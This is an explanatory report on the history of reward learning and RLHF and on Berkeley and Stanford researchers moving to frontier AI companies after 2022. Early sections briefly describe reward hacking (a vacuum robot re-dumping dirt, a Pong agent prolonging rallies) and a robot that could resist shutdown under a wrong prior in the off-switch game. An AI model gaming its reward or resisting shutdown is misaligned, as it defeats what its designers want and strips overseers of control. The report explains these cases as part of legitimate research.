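# Reward-learning researchers who moved from universities to frontier AI companies after 2022

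## What was academic reward learning, and who worked on it before 2022?

Reward learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or corrections. The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and gradually favours the actions that score well. The rule that produces the score is called the reward function. Programmers usually write this rule by hand, but in reward learning the machine infers it from human feedback. University groups, especially at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Stanford, developed much of the theory and many of the robotics applications. After 2022, several of their professors and many of their graduates joined frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

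### Why not write the reward function by hand?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows an example from the AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner earns reward each time it cleans up some dirt, so it scores highest by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again until the battery runs out. Researchers use the term reward misspecification for a mismatch like the one between what the programmer rewarded, cleaning, and what the owner wanted, a clean floor. They call the robot's behavior reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward function as written in a way its designers did not want.

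The programmer can fix this fault by rewarding how clean the floor is, so that dumping dirt no longer raises the score. But the new function still leaves out the cat, the vase on the low shelf and noise that could disturb the neighbours at night, and a system that searches hard for high scores may sacrifice anything the function omits.

For many tasks, it is hard to see how to write even a first draft of a reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what formula identifies a well-scrambled egg, though most people can recognise one. Reward learning is useful when people can do a task, or recognise when it is done well, but can't write down a reward for it.

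### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

One way to learn a reward function is to watch what people do. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of finding the reward function that best explains a person's observed behaviour. A machine that watches a driver brake early and leave long gaps can infer that the driver gives safety some weight against speed. It is harder to infer how much weight, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a function that assigns zero reward to everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Researchers have to add assumptions to choose among these functions. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of their taking an action rises exponentially with its value, so good choices are likely but mistakes remain possible.

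Watching only helps where somebody can perform the task. Preference learning needs less from the person, who just judges which of two options is better. Nobody has to be able to do a backflip to tell a good one from a bad one. To turn such judgements into a reward function, researchers mostly use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

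Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options. If they are equal, the model gives each option a 50% chance of being picked. If r_A is 1 higher than r_B, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that the person picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. At a difference of 3, the chance is about 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

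In practice, the machine uses the formula to search for the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If people pick A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting reward for A is about 1 higher than the reward for B. Rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100, so comparisons alone cannot fix the zero point of the scale.

Under the model, people make mistakes when two options are close and almost never when they are far apart. Real raters also get bored and click the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the 73% above to about 71% and caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the difference.

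### The assistance game

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers what a person wants by watching them act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with this. The first is that a robot that watches someone drink coffee every morning might start wanting coffee itself, when it should learn only that the person wants it. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of satisfying the human's reward function, whatever that turns out to be. The harder problem is that the method assumes the person acts as if alone, and someone who makes coffee efficiently without regard to the robot is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the task and point out where the spare beans are, and a good learner would ask questions, none of which the method allows for.

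Their alternative is the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It has two players, a human and a robot, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state of the world s, the players' actions a_H and a_R, and a parameter θ that encodes what the human wants. At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random. The human sees θ, but the robot sees only the state and starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, called a prior, which the human also knows. At each step, both players act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. A transition rule then gives the probabilities of the next state, and a discount factor sets the weight of later rewards.

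Suppose the human wants either coffee or tea, and the robot is 60% sure that it is coffee. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, so making coffee at once earns the robot 0.6 on average. If it asks first and gets a truthful answer, it earns 0.9, because the interruption subtracts 0.1. So the robot asks, even though nobody programmed a rule about asking. Asking is the better choice whenever the robot's confidence is below 90%.

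By the same arithmetic, a robot that is 95% sure expects 0.95 from acting and has no reason to ask, which is a problem if its confidence comes from a poor prior. Russell (2020) concedes in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* that the off-switch game, a closely related model, has the same weakness. In that game, a robot allows a human to switch it off because it believes that the human knows best, but it can still resist if a wrong prior leads it to believe that it already knows human preferences perfectly.

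The human, too, has reason to behave differently in an assistance game, because a slightly worse choice can give the robot better information about what she wants. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that accounts for why she might do so makes 50 of each, worth 50.

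They also tested this in simulation, on a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, and demonstrations chosen to teach did better than expert demonstrations on every measure. Because both players were programs, the result shows that teaching helps if the model is right, but it isn't evidence that people teach this way. Berkeley researchers later ran early studies with human participants. According to Russell, these confirmed that people are more complicated than simple models of them.

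Solving the game also took a lot of computation. The standard method is to imagine a coordinator who doesn't know θ and must tell the human in advance what to do for each possible value. With three actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3^10, or 59,049, different sets of instructions to consider at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the human's knowledge of everything relevant to remove this exponential factor. They also dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. Their method made larger problems feasible, but these were still planning problems with an explicit list of possible goals.

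### Who worked on it in 2021

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, who wrote the 2016 paper, were all at Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student, and *Spotlights*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), names the other three as his advisers. Russell and others founded CHAI in 2016, with headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Cornell and Michigan. A November 2021 copy of Wikipedia's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell and Michael Wellman at Michigan among CHAI's faculty.

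In September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, about 25 of whom were working towards PhDs. *CHAI 2022 Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) repeats these figures but also lists eight new affiliates, eight new graduate students and a new postdoc in the 18 months to the end of 2021, so the figures are best treated as a 2020 count.

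They also overstate how many people worked on reward learning. CHAI researchers published 54 papers in those 18 months, on subjects from robustness to social media. Of the eight main-conference papers Russell lists for NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, two are about learning rewards or preferences and a third is about assistance. The core of the field at Berkeley was probably a couple of dozen people at most.

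Many of them worked with Dragan, whose InterACT Lab studied how robots should act around, learn from and work with people, a field called human-robot interaction. (Her students overlapped with CHAI's, so adding the two groups together would count some people twice.) Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, a profile from her time as an associate professor, lists her interests as preference learning that allows for human biases, agents that assist people without having to infer their intentions, and the robustness of learned rewards. In 2020, she, Hong Jun Jeon and Smitha Milli showed that many methods of reward learning are instances of one scheme, in which the machine treats whatever the person does as a choice that carries information about the reward. Abbeel's students worked on making preference learning more efficient and easier to measure. Their work included B-Pref, a set of standard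 tests for reinforcement learning from preferences, which CHAI (2021) lists among that year's papers, with Dragan as a co-author.

The main figure at Stanford was Dorsa Sadigh, who had finished her Berkeley PhD in 2017 and ran the ILIAD group. Russell counted 33 of the 44 papers she had written since July 2016 as directly related to CHAI's research goals. CHAI had an interest in claiming her as a success, but the papers' titles support his description. Her group worked on driving and on robots that assist people, and some of this work combined demonstrations with comparisons to learn a reward function better than from either source alone. Stanford ILIAD's *Publications* includes Erdem Bıyık's May 2022 Stanford dissertation, *Learning Preferences For Interactive Autonomy*.

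Other groups were newer or smaller. Hadfield-Menell became an assistant professor at MIT in July 2021, and Jaime Fernández Fisac, another Berkeley graduate, had set up a group at Princeton. Siddharth Srivastava was writing about assistive AI at Arizona State. The University of Texas at Austin had a longer history. In 2009, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER there, a system that learned a reward function from a human trainer's feedback, and Knox wrote his 2012 thesis on the subject. Researchers outside this circle also worked on preferences, including Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag from 2011.

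The American groups were closely connected. The people who led the work at Stanford, MIT and Princeton had all trained at Berkeley, where they studied under or collaborated with the same few advisers. In a field this small, a handful of departures could probably change a lot.

### Companies were there early

Companies as well as universities worked on reward learning before 2022. The 2017 paper that first applied preference learning to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, listed no university affiliations. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI; Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. The conference version lists the sixth author, Tom Brown, at Google Brain.

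Their method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The system acts in a simulated world, and a program picks pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip in each pair is better. A neural network called the reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit its scores to these answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn higher scores from the reward model, and the process repeats with clips of the new behaviour.

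On a set of simulated robot tasks, the system needed only 700 comparisons to perform nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The system did well on some, but with real human feedback it never got past the first level of Qbert. The best-known result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers gave that feedback themselves, but hired contractors for most of the other tasks. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing, so human feedback had become cheap enough to use.

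A learned reward function can still be wrong. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training fixed the problem.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for comparisons came largely from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. They also noted that their set-up could count as an assistance game in which the human's only move is to state a preference. They claimed scale as their new contribution. In 2018, Leike and others at DeepMind followed with *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda built around reward models. Legg and Leike also collaborated with Russell and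 two CHAI doctoral students, Adam Gleave and Michael Dennis, on a 2021 paper about how to compare reward functions.

Some graduates were also moving to companies. Rohin Shah went from his Berkeley PhD to DeepMind's technical safety team, Fisac spent a year at the self-driving car company Waymo before joining Princeton, and Hadfield-Menell arranged to spend a year at Facebook before joining MIT. In September 2021, CHAI announced that Thanard Kurutach was going to Cruise, another self-driving car company, and that the research engineer Cody Wild was joining Google Research. Most still stayed in academia. Russell names the destinations of six people who left CHAI between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 (he calls all six students, though one was a postdoc). Four took academic posts, one went to Cruise, and one, Shah, went to a frontier developer.

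### 2022: RLHF becomes a product

Up to this point, most of the work concerned robots, games and small simulated worlds. Language models gave reward learning a much larger use. Learning to predict the next word of internet text doesn't teach a model to do what a user asks, and it is hard to write down what makes an answer helpful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, applied RLHF to the language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

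*InstructionCP* (2024), a later paper on adapting models to new languages, summarizes the procedure's three stages. The model first learns to imitate example answers. A reward model then learns from people's comparisons of different answers, as in 2017. Finally, the language model trains against that reward model with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization. Many of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's commercial interface, and the people who compared the answers found that InstructGPT responded more appropriately than GPT-3 and followed explicit constraints more reliably.

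InstructGPT used preference learning, but it was only a limited version of the assistance game. Russell had described the point of CHAI's approach as avoiding a fixed objective, so that the machine stays uncertain about people's preferences and keeps learning about them while it runs. With InstructGPT, most of that learning happens before release. The company gathers comparisons, fits a reward model to them and trains the language model to score well on it. The released model has no explicit probabilities for what its user might want. It may ask a clarifying question, but only if raters rewarded such questions, not because it has calculated that asking is better than guessing.

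OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and used much the same procedure to train it. A year later, the survey *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023) examined whether open-source models were catching up with it. Fitting a reward function to human judgements had become a routine step in building a mass-market product, and companies needed people who knew how to do it.

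## Who moved to AI companies, on what terms and why?

Anca Dragan, who led much of Berkeley's work on reward learning, now heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind while on leave from her professorship. (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want.) Dorsa Sadigh, who runs the Stanford group, is on partial leave until the end of May 2027, though Stanford doesn't name an employer. In 2026 journalists began counting the professors at AI companies, but their counts include physicists, economists and philosophers, so they are a poor measure of how many reward-learning researchers moved.

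### Two professors on leave

A researcher counts here as having moved out of academic reward learning if they had a substantial record in reward learning, human-robot interaction or assistance games and started a job at a company after 2022. This excludes the many engineers who use RLHF at companies but never researched it at a university. It also excludes Rohin Shah, who moved from Berkeley to DeepMind before ChatGPT was released. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025, Shah led DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people can.

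Dragan meets both conditions. Sadigh has the research record, and her leave is certain, but it isn't proof of a company job.

| Name | University post | Company post | Start date | Terms | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Associate professor, UC Berkeley | Head of AI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind | In post by August 2024 | On leave; no public end date | Holds both posts |
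| Dorsa Sadigh | Associate professor, Stanford | Stanford names none | Leave began 1 June 2025 | Partial leave to 31 May 2027 | Still on the Stanford faculty |

By 28 August 2024, Dragan was Google DeepMind's lead for AI safety and alignment, the role the company gave when introducing her in its podcast episode *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024). In July 2026, the safety research organisation FAR.AI listed her as both a director at Google DeepMind and an associate professor at Berkeley.

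In her biography for Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, she says she leads several teams responsible for the safety of the current Gemini models and for preparing for more capable ones. Part of their work is helping models understand human preferences, which is close to what she did at Berkeley. The teams also deal with present-day harms, catastrophic risks, deliberate attacks on the models and differences in people's values.

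Dragan had worked with industry before. By the time she wrote the biography, she had consulted for the self-driving car company Waymo for six years, advising on how to deploy a safety-critical system that relied increasingly on machine learning. She did this while working as a professor and running a lab, but she took leave to manage DeepMind's safety teams. She still describes herself as running her Berkeley lab, InterACT, and as one of the lead investigators at CHAI.

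Stanford University's *Dorsa Sadigh* gives the exact dates of Sadigh's leave, but the leave is harder to interpret. The course lists there give some idea of what changed. In each of the three academic years before the leave, she taught a course on the principles of AI in the autumn and another on robot autonomy in the winter. For 2025–26, Stanford lists only individual work under her name, such as supervised reading, research projects and practical training. She is still the main dissertation adviser of three doctoral students.

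Dorsa Sadigh stopped giving lecture courses during her partial leave from Stanford but kept advising students. Nothing else about the leave is certain, including the reason for it. A professor might take partial leave to join a company, start one, write a book or look after a relative. In 2026, *Dorsa Sadigh*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), still described her as a Stanford professor who works on robots that learn from people, and mentioned neither the leave nor a company.

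### Leave, resignation and first jobs

Moves between universities and companies differ mainly in how easy they are to reverse. A professor who resigns has to find a new post if she wants to return. On full leave she keeps her post but stops most of her university work, and on partial leave she continues more of it. In a joint appointment she works for both employers, with no set date for choosing between them. Consulting, like Dragan's for Waymo, takes less time than any of these arrangements.

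Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research lab often let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time before ChatGPT was released. These joint appointments allowed them to train graduate students while doing research for the company. Professors who spoke to Fortune disagreed about whether such posts had become rarer, and neither side gave figures. Some said they were as common as ever, while an academic at New York University thought competition for talent had reduced their number.

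Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues who have gone to AI labs on leave to stay in industry when their leave ends, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of a July 2026 report by the technology news site The Information.

Some evidence from earlier moves supports him. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿), in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), cites a 2026 working paper that tracked about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. About 70% of those who moved to companies were still at one five years later. But anyone with five years of history by 2026 must have moved by 2021, before the current boom. The figure also covers every kind of departure, and people who kept a post to return to are presumably more likely to return than people who resigned. Sadigh's leave ends in 2027, so her case should be an early test,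 if she went to a company.

Alex Turner's case is different because he resigned from Google DeepMind in protest at its contract with the Pentagon, as he told Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. He had joined the company after a PhD at Oregon State University and a postdoc at CHAI, the Berkeley centre that many reward-learning researchers came from. He isn't a clear case of a reward-learning researcher who moved, because his own work is mostly on neighbouring problems. His thesis was about stopping AI systems from seeking power, and he helped develop steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity as it runs.

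New PhDs who join companies aren't leaving university posts, and by 2022 most new AI PhDs took company jobs. According to Stanford AI Index figures that 爱范儿 quotes, companies and universities each took about 41% of new AI PhDs in 2011, but by 2022 companies took 70.7% and universities 20%. By contrast, most of the few CHAI leavers whom Russell listed for 2020 and 2021 had stayed in academia. The list is too short to prove much, but it suggests that a reward-learning graduate from CHAI who joined a frontier developer in 2024 made a choice that was already usual among new AI PhDs but had been less common among earlier CHAI graduates.

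In her Underline biography, Dragan says she is proudest of her former students, and lists their faculty positions at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton and their jobs at DeepMind, Waymo and Meta.

### The wider movement in 2026

Professors have been leaving for technology companies for more than a decade. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* traces the shift to 2013, when Google bought a startup that had grown out of Geoffrey Hinton's lab at the University of Toronto, and Hinton and two of his graduate students went to work for Google.

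In July 2026 The Atlantic counted more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to De Agostini (2026) in *Intelligenza artificiale*. De Agostini adds that observers think the true number is higher. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) gives the same figure, and 爱范儿 calls it a rough tally. All three take it from The Atlantic, so they don't independently confirm it.

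The Atlantic counted 80 people who were at the four companies, whenever they had arrived, so the figure is not the number of departures in 2026. It can include both someone who resigned a professorship ten years ago and someone who went on leave last month, although their universities are in very different positions. Calculating a rate of departure would require knowing when each person left and how many professors there were to begin with.

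The count also covers many subjects. Anthropic's recent hires included an economist from Stanford, a theoretical physicist from Maryland and a philosopher from the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI hired mathematicians and specialists in black holes and string theory, and DeepMind has a group of philosophers. Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors in the months after May 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. The hire closest to reward learning was the head of Dragan's department at Berkeley, electrical engineering and computer sciences, who went to Anthropic.

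The Information named individuals. As 张 relays its list, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign joined Meta in July 2026, the physicist Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic the same month, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google DeepMind in March. Jain went on academic leave. It was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching or take full leave. (张 places Barkeshli at the University of Virginia. He is probably the theoretical physicist whom The Atlantic places at Maryland, so some details at second hand are unreliable.)

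Jain's work is less closely related to reward learning than it sounds. He studied reinforcement learning for small models that anyone can download and modify, and researchers can do that work without asking where the reward function comes from.

Gonzalez said that faculty departures had risen sharply in 2026 and that the knock-on effects were worse than most people realised. He sees what happens in his own department and presumably hears about others, but that isn't a count. Even if he is right about computer science as a whole, the reward-learning cases don't fit that timing. Dragan was at DeepMind two years before these reports, and Sadigh's leave began a year before.

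The national total can understate the effect on reward learning because the field is small. Perhaps ten professors led the work in 2021. If two of them are wholly or partly on leave, that is a fifth of the field's leaders, but only 2.5% of a count of 80 people across physics, economics, philosophy and computer science.

### Why did they go?

Before she moved to DeepMind, Dragan wrote in her Future of Life Institute profile, as a Berkeley professor, that she was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to "general AI" anytime soon. But she worried that the methods of the time didn't let designers build systems that avoid harmful side effects, which she thought could be catastrophic for society even if the systems were capable only at narrow tasks.

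This argument for safety research applies to any capable system that many people use, regardless of when general AI arrives, and it is a reason to work at the companies that build such systems. So Dragan could have taken the job without changing her mind about general AI. She may have changed it anyway, since her teams now prepare for more capable models and for catastrophic risks.

In the summary of her July 2025 lecture at a major machine-learning conference, *What to optimize for*, Dragan describes the move as a continuation of her earlier work. She began with the motion of a robot arm during her PhD, went on to virtual assistants and self-driving cars at Berkeley and Waymo, and then turned to Gemini. Throughout, she writes, she cared less about how to optimise than about what to optimise, which she considered the deeper and harder question, and that experience now helps her make Gemini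 helpful and safe. By this account, she moved to apply what she knew to a system that a great many people use. Her earlier research fits the account, although people tend to see continuity in their careers when they look back.

爱范儿 gives a more practical reason. It reports that when Dragan joined DeepMind, she was clear that she needed the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. This account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than her own words, but it is plausible.

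Any university could have afforded the 2017 experiments with RLHF, but large language models are far more expensive to train. 爱范儿 reports that academic labs independently developed about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s and less than 10% in the 2020s. A professor can still study reward learning on small models, but she can't be sure the results hold for the largest ones.

More computing power would only partly solve this problem. Researchers at a university that could rent as many chips as it liked still couldn't examine a company's unreleased model, the human judgements behind its reward model or the records of how the system behaved during training. Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, note that staff at these companies use models months ahead of anything the public can get. A government could fund a shared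 computing centre for universities, but the companies would still decide who sees their models.

Gonzalez, who is still at Berkeley, speaks mostly about resources. He said that if he had access to industry's resources, he would find it very hard to return to research with graduate students who have very little equipment. This is a reason to join a company, and it's also why he expects few people to return from leave.

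Influence is another attraction. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026) reports that AI researchers care about what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, as well as computing power. Dragan has a direct say in how a major company makes its models safe, which she couldn't have had as a professor publishing papers. Shah told Wiblin that implementing safety work within a frontier company's constraints is harder than working out what to do. He wants researchers to focus on practical work that companies will use. He has an interest in this view because he runs one of the teams that would use such work, but he also knows better than most outsiders which ideas a company adopts.

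By contrast, Turner objected that Google's Pentagon contract lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He considered the contract a breach of the promise on which Google had acquired DeepMind, and he told Shapira that people well known inside Google for caring about AI ethics "largely didn't act". His complaint is compatible with Dragan's reasons for working there, because a safety team may have a lot of influence over how a model behaves and almost none over which customers the company accepts.

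Turner, Shah and Dragan joined the same company with quite different views of the danger. Turner put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25%. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing goals its makers never intended, is plausible but unlikely. Dragan, at least earlier, doubted that general AI was near. A shared belief in imminent disaster therefore can't explain their moves.

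Pay is harder to assess because few people publicly give it as their reason for taking a job, but it probably played a part. Exame estimates that an Anthropic employee who received $100,000 of shares in 2023 would have held about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before accounting for dilution and limits on selling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was reportedly worried that new recruits were coming for the money and not the mission. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in companies now earn about $1.5 million a year more than the best-paid 1% in universities, according to 爱范儿.

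Some researchers also think they should move soon, even if they would like to stay at a university for now. Exame reports that they expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems take over part of the work of developing new models. This is not evidence that Dragan reasoned the same way. Her own statements are about the research problem, and her reported demands were for resources to work on it.

How universities could respond depends on why researchers leave. If they leave mainly for computing power, a large public computing centre might keep some of them. It would do much less for those who want to examine unreleased models or change a product that millions use. The most a university can offer that group may be a joint appointment or generous leave, which at least keeps a link to the company. Most departments could not match the companies' pay.

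### Why did others stay?

Staying in academia was not rare among reward-learning researchers. Hadfield-Menell and Fisac both chose faculty posts, although each had also arranged a year at a company. But they made that decision before ChatGPT was released, when the job market was different.

The fullest public case for declining a company post comes from outside the field. In September 2026, Chandar and Frazier, the latter at the University of Texas, explained why they had chosen not to work at the AI labs. They accept much of what attracts others. They say the median OpenAI researcher uses AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour, and that people with access to such tools will be more productive and powerful. But they worry about people without that access. As professors and students leave universities, knowledge collects in what they call the "Silicon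 Tower", and society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

In reward learning, this argument applies when a company claims that its model does what users want because it scores well on a reward model. To check the claim, an outsider needs to know how a learned reward can go wrong and must not depend on the company for a salary. If everybody with that knowledge works for a frontier developer, regulators and courts have nobody independent to ask. The argument's weakness is that a professor without access to current models might stay independent but gradually lose touch with the systems she is supposed to judge.

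Both sides have a point, and the answer probably depends on how many professors remain outside companies. If plenty do, one more who moves to a company may do more good there than at a university. This argument is stronger for machine learning as a whole than for a field with about ten senior people.

Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing, argues that when leading researchers join companies that keep their models closed, the West becomes less able to compete with its Chinese rivals in open-source AI. 张 adds that academic computer scientists publish work that helps other people train and deploy models more cheaply and safely, and that this public knowledge grows more slowly once they join closed companies. But this harm falls mostly on other people, and very little of it on the researcher deciding whether to take a job.

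One New York University academic told Fortune that he had received many offers from industry but that his commitments to the university came first.

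## What happened to their students and to the supply of new researchers?

A professor who takes a company job can reduce the supply of new researchers if she spends less time with her current students, takes on fewer new ones or stops teaching courses, or if her graduates follow her into industry. In reward learning, the clearest change so far is in teaching. Enrolled students have continued to finish their doctorates, and it is too early to judge the effect on admissions. Most graduates now go to companies and non-profits, but so do most graduates whose advisers stayed at the university.

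### Students already enrolled

Sadigh remained the main adviser of three doctoral students during her leave, Jennifer Grannen, Joey Hejna and Priya Sundaresan, and all three finished in 2026, according to Stanford ILIAD's *People*. Each took five years, as did five of the seven doctoral students who graduated from the group before them. This is weak evidence about the effect of her leave, because four of those five years came before it.

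Sadigh's leave may matter more for the twelve doctoral students still in her group. Six of them have a second adviser at Stanford to turn to if she has less time, but the other six may not have anyone else. For four of those six, the second adviser is Chelsea Finn, who works on robot learning. These arrangements probably aren't a response to Sadigh's leave, since four of the group's ten doctoral graduates also had a second adviser. Stanford also lists Sadigh as programme adviser to 14 master's students.

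Dragan also still has ties to doctoral students. She and Daniel Klein, who works on language, jointly advised Jessy Lin's thesis, *Collaborative Language Agents*, which appears in *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a copy of a Berkeley thesis list. CHAI's *Our People* lists Dragan and Russell as Micah Carroll's advisers. Lin and Carroll both started in 2020, well before Dragan went to Google DeepMind, and each had another adviser at Berkeley when she left.

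She also kept writing papers with students. Her dblp publication list, *Anca D. Dragan*, includes several from ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, with co-authors including Carroll and Cassidy Laidlaw, another Berkeley doctoral student. Conference papers appear months after the work is done, so these are better evidence of her work with students in 2024 than in 2026.

Dragan was still advising at least one doctoral student when they finished in 2026, but there is no record of how many other students she has or how often she sees them. None of the 37 people in the class of 2026 presented by BAIR (2026), Berkeley's AI research lab, names her as an adviser, but that list is incomplete because it omits Lin. The thesis list also has gaps. It leaves out Niklas Lauffer, a student of Russell's who is in BAIR's class.

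### New doctoral students

CHAI's list gives a start year for almost every doctoral student. Counting Olivia Watkins, who has since left, eleven started between 2019 and 2021 and nine between 2022 and 2024. Eight students started in autumn 2020 or autumn 2021, which matches the number of new graduate students Russell reported for that period, so the list seems fairly complete for those years.

Only one student, Karim Abdel Sadek, has a start date of 2025, compared with an average of about 3.3 a year from 2019 to 2024. The difference could be chance. If intakes followed a Poisson distribution with that average, one student or none would start in about 16% of years. CHAI is also slow to update its list, which still has Lauffer and Hanlin Zhu as current students although both are in BAIR's class of 2026, so it may be missing some newcomers.

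Of the ten students who started in 2022 or later, six name an adviser in their CHAI biographies. Five name Russell, one of them jointly with Nika Haghtalab, and the sixth names Abbeel. None names Dragan. She may have taken on students outside CHAI, or may be advising some of the four who name nobody, but there is no evidence that she has admitted a doctoral student since she joined DeepMind.

Start years for Sadigh's group are public only for people who have left. Its ten doctoral graduates started between 2017 and 2021, about two a year. If the twelve current students also take about five years, most of them started in 2021 or later, so the group was probably growing slightly when her leave began. These dates don't show whether she admitted anyone in autumn 2025, the first intake after her leave began.

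### Courses and younger students

Sadigh stopped teaching two lecture courses, a general one on AI and one on robot autonomy. The robotics course was listed under aeronautics, electrical engineering and mechanical engineering as well as computer science, so it reached students who might never have studied the subject otherwise. Stanford can give both courses to other lecturers. It may lose little in the AI course, since many people could teach it, but more in the robotics course, depending on who takes it over.

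It is harder to establish whether Dragan still teaches. An undated UC Tech News profile, *AI agents that do what we want*, mentions her hope of one day teaching a graduate course on how AI models meet humans. That suggests she would like to keep teaching, but it isn't evidence that she is teaching now.

Groups like Sadigh's also train people before they start a doctorate. ILIAD lists 22 former master's students, undergraduates, visitors and interns, and 13 of them went on to doctoral programmes, at universities including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford. One, Jerry He, went from a Stanford master's to a Berkeley doctorate and is presumably the Jerry Zhi-Yang He who wrote one of the 2025 papers with Dragan. If a professor on leave takes fewer students before their doctorates, the loss will first appear several years later, in other universities' doctoral programmes.

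### Where did the graduates go?

The table shows the number of doctoral students who left CHAI and ILIAD, by the kind of employer listed. The ILIAD rows show first jobs. The first two CHAI rows show the most recent job CHAI lists, and the 2026 row comes from BAIR.

| Group and year of leaving | Students | University | Frontier developer | Other company | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, up to 2021 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
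| CHAI, 2022–24 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| CHAI, 2026 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ILIAD, 2022–24 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| ILIAD, 2025–26 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell and Fisac, three of the seven people who left CHAI by 2021, have university posts, compared with only Erdem Bıyık among the 19 people in the other rows. The early group would look even more academic if counted by first job, because Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Vael Gates both took university postdocs in 2021 before moving on. Smitha Milli, listed at Meta in the table, also held a postdoc after leaving in 2022. CHAI gives no dates for two other students of Russell's, Scott Emmons, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Filan, now at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

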